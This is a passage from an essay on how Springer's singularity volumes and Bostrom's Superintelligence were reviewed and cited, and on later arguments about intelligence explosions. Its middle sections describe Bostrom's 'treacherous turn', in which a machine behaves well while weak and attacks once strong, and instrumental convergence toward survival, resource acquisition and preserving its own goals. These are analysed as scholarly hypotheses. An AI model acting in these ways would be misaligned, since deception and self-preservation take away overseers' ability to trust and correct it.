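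After publication, McCluskey also made shorter objections to three other chapters, of the sort a good referee makes. Miller worries that investors would push a company towards dangerous AI, but McCluskey doubted that small investors would understand what the company was building. He could not tell whether Pearce thought that a lack of conscious experience would make machines less capable or merely indifferent to their goals. Arel wants to limit an AI's resources and educate people out of their fear of it. McCluskey asked what would stop the machine from using other computers, and why anyone should want less fear if the danger is real.

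A. P. Nazaretyan also reviewed *Singularity Hypotheses* in *Minds and Machines*. The four-page review cites only two works, Kurzweil's best-known book and Nazaretyan's own Russian study of global forecasting. Springer publishes *Minds and Machines* too, but a review there is still a better sign of academic interest than a quotation on a sales page. Harold Linstone, editor-in-chief of *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*, reviewed the book for his own journal, and the book's editors posted excerpts from his draft on the book's blog. He found the book "very thought-provoking", especially the sceptical part, and complained only that it neglected some of the most incisive writing on the subject. He called Modis's chapter excellent. Modis says he was on the editorial board of Linstone's journal in 2005, so Linstone was not a complete outsider.

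The other notices on the blog are endorsements, some by people with ties to contributors. Hutter praised the book, but Muehlhauser and Salamon had thanked him for comments on their chapter and presented his work as a breakthrough. The sociologist Ted Goertzel gave it five stars on Amazon and accused many of the sceptics of attacking straw men. He had written a paper with Ben Goertzel, a contributor on the other side of the debate. Their praise should count for less than an outsider's, though these ties do not make it insincere.

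The Stanford computer scientist Terry Winograd recommended the book in *Review by Terry Winograd* (2016), but called the arguments for and against the singularity "less interesting" than the fact that many serious people care about the topic. Their interest is evidence of academic standing, but very little evidence that anyone's argument is sound.

David Wood, co-founder of the phone software company Symbian and chair of the London Futurists, wrote something close to a real review. In the full text on the blog, he said that a rigorous field did not yet exist, but he hoped one would emerge from the present "murkiness and wishful thinking", as astronomy had emerged from astrology. He said contributors were often "speaking right past each other" without grasping one another's main points.

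Springer's sales page for *Singularity Hypotheses* has a shorter version of Wood's comments. It keeps his opening remark about the impending birth of a rigorous field, then skips to his congratulations to the editors, with an ellipsis marking the cut. Springer kept his remarks that he often disagreed with contributors and that the subject was still immature, but removed his most specific criticism. That criticism was accurate, given how many of the sceptics had criticised only Kurzweil.

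Publicity for *The Technological Singularity* (2017), edited by Callaghan, Miller and colleagues, quotes only one review, by G. R. Mayforth in *Computing Reviews* (2018). Mayforth called the papers well written and all relevant, and credited the editors with presenting all sides of the issue. That credit is generous, because the book has no sceptical part and no printed responses.

### What peer review could settle

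The editors of the 2012 volume have a reasonable defence, because Springer had created the series partly for controversial subjects and an objection usually followed a doubtful argument. Muehlhauser's account of being reviewed also suggests that the process did some good. He received both useful and useless comments on his two chapters, acted on the useful ones, ignored the rest and thought both chapters significantly better as a result. He and Salamon thank anonymous reviewers as well as named colleagues. But the review was evidently light if an author could decide which comments to ignore. A journal referee could have recommended rejection if an author ignored a comment the referee thought important.

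Stricter review could not have removed the speculation, because referees in 2012 had no way to find out whether an intelligence explosion would happen. A claim is speculative when it goes well beyond the evidence available at the time, and it may still turn out to be true. Referees can catch outright mistakes and missing literature, and they can ask authors to say how uncertain they are, as Muehlhauser and Salamon did about their forecast. The fair complaint against the volumes is that the chapters differ greatly in how well the authors separate what they know from what they guess, and that Springer's description of them all as "authoritative" hides the difference.

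### Two claims in late 2026

Some of the guesses are now easier to check. In a footnote to their second claim, Muehlhauser and Salamon borrow a point from Hanson about AI that can do only part of the work of designing AI. If machines do a share p of the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, the whole job becomes 1/(1 − p) times faster. Going from 50 to 51 per cent raises the speed-up only from 2 to about 2.04, whereas going from 98 to 99 per cent doubles it, from 50 to 100. On this view, the tasks left to people are a bottleneck until nearly all the work is automated.

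Recent reports from the leading companies broadly fit that picture. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI thought its tools were meaningfully speeding up research, but expected bottlenecks to keep overall progress slower than its measures of coding and experiments suggested. People still set the priorities. The November sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reported that agents succeeded unaided on 46 per cent of tasks of two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Because this rate covers only the tasks researchers handed over, rather than all research, it cannot be used directly in the formula.

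Decrypt (2026) reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. But Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, has since told an interviewer that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in its recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). The footnote's point about bottlenecks has held up well so far. The larger claim about an explosion remains untested, because it concerns machines that are better than people at designing AI as a whole.

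Bringsjord and his co-authors' remark about programming has held up much worse. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved checking training runs, but failed at 75 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. A 25 per cent success rate would be poor for a specialist engineer, but a mediocre novice could hardly have started on most of those tasks.

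## Did Springer matter more than Oxford University Press and other publishers?

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which Oxford University Press published in 2014, mattered more than either of Springer's edited volumes. It reached a much wider public and became a main target for philosophers who doubt that an intelligence explosion is likely. Springer's journals mattered more than its books. One published a central part of Bostrom's argument two years before the book, and another has since published some of the most careful criticism.

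Oxford was also earlier. *AI risk bibliography (draft)*, a list posted on LessWrong, includes the roboticist Hans Moravec's *Robot*, which Oxford published in 1999. In 2008 Oxford published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, with a 38-page chapter by Yudkowsky on AI as both a danger and a possible protection against other dangers. Other chapters covered hazards that scholars already studied, such as asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war, so the book placed AI risk alongside established academic subjects five years before Springer released *Singularity Hypotheses*.

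### One author and one argument

An edited volume on a disputed subject has no thesis of its own. Refuting Muehlhauser and Salamon refutes only one chapter of the 2012 volume, and several of the other contributors disagree with them. *Superintelligence* makes a single argument over more than 300 pages. Bostrom describes how machines might come to exceed human intelligence, argues that the result could easily be catastrophic, and then examines ways to prevent that. As the sole author, he had to make the parts fit together, and critics knew whose argument to answer.

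Oxford also sold the book to general readers, at £18.99. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review in the Elsevier journal *Futures*, mentioned recommendations from Bill Gates and Elon Musk. Musk had given $10 million for research on AI safety, including $1.5 million towards a centre led by Bostrom. No Springer chapter had attracted similar money or famous readers, though neither shows that an argument is sound.

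Brundage wrote that serious discussion before Bostrom's book had mostly been confined to conference papers, journalistic books and "wide-ranging edited volumes", and gave the 2012 Springer volume as his example of the last. He found Bostrom's book clearer, more rigorous, more comprehensive and more up to date than this earlier work. In 2013, even Yudkowsky, who had written for the Springer volume, was recommending Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter as something to read while waiting for Bostrom's book.

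### What the reviewers objected to

Brundage thought Bostrom had shown that people should take the risks seriously, but had not shown that an explosion would happen. Much depends on a simple formula in the book:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected a "crossover point" after which the system would contribute more to its own improvement than its developers did. Progress might then become very fast.

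Brundage reported three doubts about this. Robin Hanson argued that intelligence is a name for being good at many separate mental tasks, so there is no single place to improve it and no obvious way for one project to outrun the rest of the world. The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology makes it progress faster. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio suggested that machines might run into the same limits of complexity that people do, and would then know more than we do without being enormously more intelligent. Brundage also found the policy chapters rather abstract. Bostrom says society should speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones, but gives little help in deciding which are which.

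Ben Goertzel (2015), who had contributed to the 2012 volume, wrote a much less friendly review, *Superintelligence*, which ran to 33 pages in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. He said that Yudkowsky had already put forward all the big ideas in Bostrom's book, but credited Bostrom with giving them the detail and force of a first-rate analytic philosopher, much as Chalmers had done for the singularity. His main complaint was that Bostrom hedges each sentence so carefully that nobody could prove it wrong, while the choice of topics and the phrasing suggest that disaster is likely. One chapter is called "Is the default outcome doom?", but Goertzel thought it showed only that doom is possible.

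Springer's *Minds and Machines* also published a five-page review of the book by the philosopher Paul Thorn, *Nick Bostrom* (Thorn, 2015), and an article by John Danaher that compares Bostrom with "sceptical theists". Sceptical theists believe that apparently pointless suffering is no evidence against God, because God may have reasons we can't grasp. Bostrom warns of a "treacherous turn", in which a machine behaves well while it is weak and attacks once it is strong, so good behaviour doesn't prove that it is safe. Danaher worries that someone who reasons this way may have to stop relying on a lot of ordinary evidence. The comparison is fair as a warning, though people can test a machine in ways they can't test God.

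Like the better Springer chapters, the Oxford book is less convincing that disaster is likely than that it is possible. Its advantage over them is that a reader can see how each possibility bears on the next.

### The orthogonality thesis

One part of Bostrom's argument appeared with several publishers. In *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012), published in *Minds and Machines*, he argued that an agent of almost any degree of intelligence could, in principle, have almost any ultimate aim. He called this the orthogonality thesis because intelligence and goals vary independently, like two axes at right angles. Brundage's example is someone as clever as Einstein whose only ambition is to count the blades of grass in a yard. Such a person would be strange, but the idea isn't contradictory. If the thesis is true, nobody can assume that a machine will become kind as it becomes intelligent.

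The article paired this with a second thesis, instrumental convergence, which holds that machines with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as survival, acquiring resources and keeping their final goals unchanged. Omohundro had made a similar argument at the first AGI conference in 2008, in proceedings from IOS Press. Bostrom then restated both theses in *Superintelligence*. Brundage and Goertzel, reviewing the book, took the orthogonality thesis from page 107 rather than from the article. Many other readers probably found it in the book too.

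Goertzel criticized the words "in principle" in Bostrom's statement of the thesis. According to thermodynamics, he wrote, your head could in principle reassemble itself into a three-headed robotic chicken devoted to Chairman Mao, but nobody worries about this. He thought it more useful to ask which goals intelligent machines are likely to have in practice. People will design and teach those machines, he argued, so their goals will not be selected at random from all possible goals.

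Goertzel is right that the thesis doesn't address probability. But it was an answer to people who thought intelligence alone would guarantee good behaviour, and a bare possibility is enough to answer them. Goertzel's criticism is stronger against instrumental convergence, one of the further arguments Bostrom needs to show that the danger is likely. Bostrom says a "broad spectrum" of machines would share certain intermediate goals, and Goertzel asks whether that means 90 per cent of them or 0.01 per cent. He also suggests that a machine willing to build successors with different goals might beat one that insists on preserving its own.

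Ten years later, philosophers were still arguing about that last point, again in a Springer journal. Rhyss (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, announced a paper with Helena Ward and Jen Semler in *Philosophical Studies*. They argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing to pursue anything it still wants. A defender of Bostrom can reply that the agent still has the goal while deciding whether to drop it, and can foresee that dropping it will make success less likely.

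### Who cites the Springer volumes?

As of about May 2024, the citation database Dimensions listed 84 publications that cite the 2012 volume. It also listed 20 citations for an item from the 2017 volume, apparently a single chapter. The aggregator SciSpace gives an undated count of 70 for another chapter in that volume, the MIRI research agenda (Soares and Fallenstein, 2017). For *Superintelligence*, Academic Influence's *Nick Bostrom* gives an undated figure of 611. The book is clearly cited more than the volumes, but these databases count different things, so the figures don't show that it is seven times as influential.

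Records for whole books can also miss much of the interest in their chapters. On Mendeley, a program that researchers use to store papers, 82 people had saved *Singularity Hypotheses* as a book, while 122 had saved one of its chapters, Muehlhauser and Salamon's *Intelligence Explosion*.

PhilPapers, an index of philosophy, lists seven works that cite that chapter, the newest from 2024. Two come from researchers close to the institutes that worried about AI. Kaj Sotala wrote about how quickly machines could overtake people, and Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman wrote about races between AI developers. Two others are a book by Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, who argue that human-level AI is mathematically impossible, and a paper by Christian Hoffmann, who asks AI researchers for more modesty. The other three are Danaher's article, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, and an essay on democracy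 in Neal Asher's science fiction. The chapter had become a convenient reference both for people who agreed with it and for those who thought it badly mistaken.

Citation counts often merge a printed chapter with earlier versions. Muehlhauser posted *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, 'Intelligence Explosion'* on LessWrong while the chapter was under review, and by the end of March 2012 the post linked to a preprint, a year before Springer released the book. Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey in the 2017 volume had already appeared as a MIRI report in 2013 and a *Physica Scripta* article in 2015. MIRI's research agenda also exists in two forms, with *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* describing six research areas and the Springer chapter grouping the work into three categories. These pieces would have received some citations without Springer, but we can't tell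 from the counts how many.

### Thorstad's case against the hypothesis

Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), published in *Philosophical Studies*, mentions both Springer volumes at the start as signs that the hypothesis has plenty of advocates. That undersells the first volume, which also included sceptics. Thorstad takes from it his definition of a singularity hypothesis, Modis's warning that fast growth often flattens out, and Loosemore and Goertzel's target of machines 100 to 1,000 times more intelligent than people. He also quotes the Horvitz and Selman panel. But the arguments he chooses to refute come from Chalmers's 2010 article and Bostrom's book.

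Thorstad grants that machines may reach roughly human intelligence. He doubts that their intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate until it was hundreds or thousands of times ours. Ordinary exponential growth may be too slow for that. At 2 per cent a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years. He gives five reasons for doubt:

1. The claim is extraordinary, so it needs very strong evidence.
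2. Good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved over 40 drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation.
3. A single slow step can hold up the whole process, the same bottleneck that Muehlhauser and Salamon discuss in their footnote.
4. Growth runs into physical limits. The smallest transistors are already only about ten atoms across.
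5. Better hardware does not bring proportionate gains in intelligence. In chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance.

The first reason is weak on its own, because Thorstad defines an extraordinary claim as one that is improbable to begin with, and advocates would dispute that their claim is improbable. The fifth depends on the scale of measurement. Chess and Go ratings are logarithmic, so every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds of winning by ten, and a steady rise in rating means an exponential rise in the odds. This does not answer the other examples, but it shows how much the argument depends on the definition of intelligence, which Thorstad asks advocates to provide.

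Thorstad only briefly criticizes Chalmers, who had argued that more intelligent designers produce proportionately better designs. Chalmers's example was the gap between Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, and an average person, who invents nothing comparable. Thorstad replies that one case from the earliest days of computing is little evidence that gains would continue through many generations of machines. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

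He spends longer on Bostrom, who offers a worked example. Suppose that people supply a constant effort c, that the machine adds effort equal to its own intelligence I, and that recalcitrance falls as 1/I. Bostrom's formula then becomes:

dI/dt = (c + I) × I

If people alone would double the machine's intelligence every 18 months, and the machine's effort starts equal to theirs, its intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. With constant recalcitrance, growth would only be exponential.

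Bostrom argued for falling recalcitrance by citing Moore's law, as if intelligence had been doubling every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad denies both that intelligence grew at that rate and that effort stayed constant. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. Effort also grew, since by 2014 it took about 18 times as much research to keep Moore's law going as it had in 1971. On these figures, recalcitrance was rising. This is the most damaging part of the paper because it uses Bostrom's own evidence against him.

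The journal's review also visibly changed the paper. Thorstad thanks an anonymous referee for pressing him to discuss scaling laws, the formulas that relate an AI model's size and training to its errors, and he does so in a long footnote.

### Replies to the sceptics

Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, and a co-author replied to recent critics in *Rebooting the singularity*. They distinguish strong and weak versions of the hypothesis, and argue that the weak one is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety, since a machine need not be a thousand times more intelligent than people to be dangerous. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could still bring dangerous changes within a short time. Thorstad had anticipated and welcomed such arguments, but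 said anyone making them would have to show how less powerful machines could destroy humanity, and why people should act now if the threat is further away.

The strong version depends on a number that researchers can try to measure. In a common economic model, software grows at the rate δR^λ / A^β, where A is the level of software, R is research effort, and δ is a constant. λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If AI does the research on a fixed stock of computers, R rises in step with A, and the growth rate becomes δA^(λ−β). It keeps rising only if λ is larger than β, so that the ratio r = λ/β is above 1. Thorstad's second reason establishes that β is positive, but to rule out an explosion in this model he would need to show that β is at least as large as λ.

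The evidence on r is still uncertain. A reader of the post about Davidson's paper noticed that one 90 per cent interval for r began at 0.082 instead of 0.82, and the author agreed. The corrected interval, which ends at 2.42, allows for both an explosion and a slowdown. The same reader also questioned a central assumption, doubting that a thousand copies of one AI researcher would do the work of a thousand different people, since the copies would share the same blind spots. The author answered that an employer who hires a thousand people also has to accept weaker and weaker candidates. Both exchanges took place before any journal had accepted the paper.

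### Other publishers and the move to preprints

Several other publishers also released work on the singularity and superintelligence, so an author whom Springer had rejected would have had other places to try. Wiley's *Transhumanist Reader* (2013) has a chapter by Anders Sandberg on models of the singularity, as the EA Forum's *Intelligence explosion* page notes. In 2015 MIT Press published Murray Shanahan's short introduction *The Technological Singularity*, and CRC Press published Yampolskiy's *Artificial Superintelligence*. The open-access publisher MDPI turned a special issue edited by Adriana Braga and Robert Logan into a book, *AI and the Singularity* (2020).

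By 2025, much of the technical argument was appearing without a book publisher. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) credits Good with the idea of an intelligence explosion and Chalmers with an account of its dynamics. It finds measurements of r inconclusive but says developers should prepare for an explosion anyway. It also cites a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 20 per cent chance of explosive growth within two years of high-level machine intelligence. Forethought published *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which Will MacAskill co-wrote, on its own website.

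Preprints on arXiv now contain some of the detailed mathematics. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) extends the model of r by separating the gains from cheaper-to-run AI and more capable AI. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) proves that a series of self-improvements becomes infinite in finite time only if the generations take a finite total time and the gains add up to infinity. Yudkowsky's 1996 web essay had imagined speed doubling after two years, then one year, then six months, and so on, which meets both conditions in four years. Gains of 1/n shrink towards zero but also add up to infinity, so shrinking gains don't rule out a singularity if they shrink slowly enough and the generations shorten fast enough. This result goes further than Chalmers's reply to McDermott, which relied on every gain being above some fixed size.

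Preprints still draw on the older books. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (November 2026) cites Majot and Yampolskiy's chapter in the 2017 volume, alongside Chalmers and Thorstad, among works on the limits of self-improvement. One reason to prefer a preprint is that it comes out faster. The 2017 volume was published four years after its call for chapters, and a model of AI progress could be badly out of date by then.

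A few examples cannot show what share of the literature has moved, and philosophers still have reasons to use journals. Davidson's co-author told forum readers that they aimed to publish their paper in a journal, even though space limits left less room for detail and they could not rely on estimates without published evidence.
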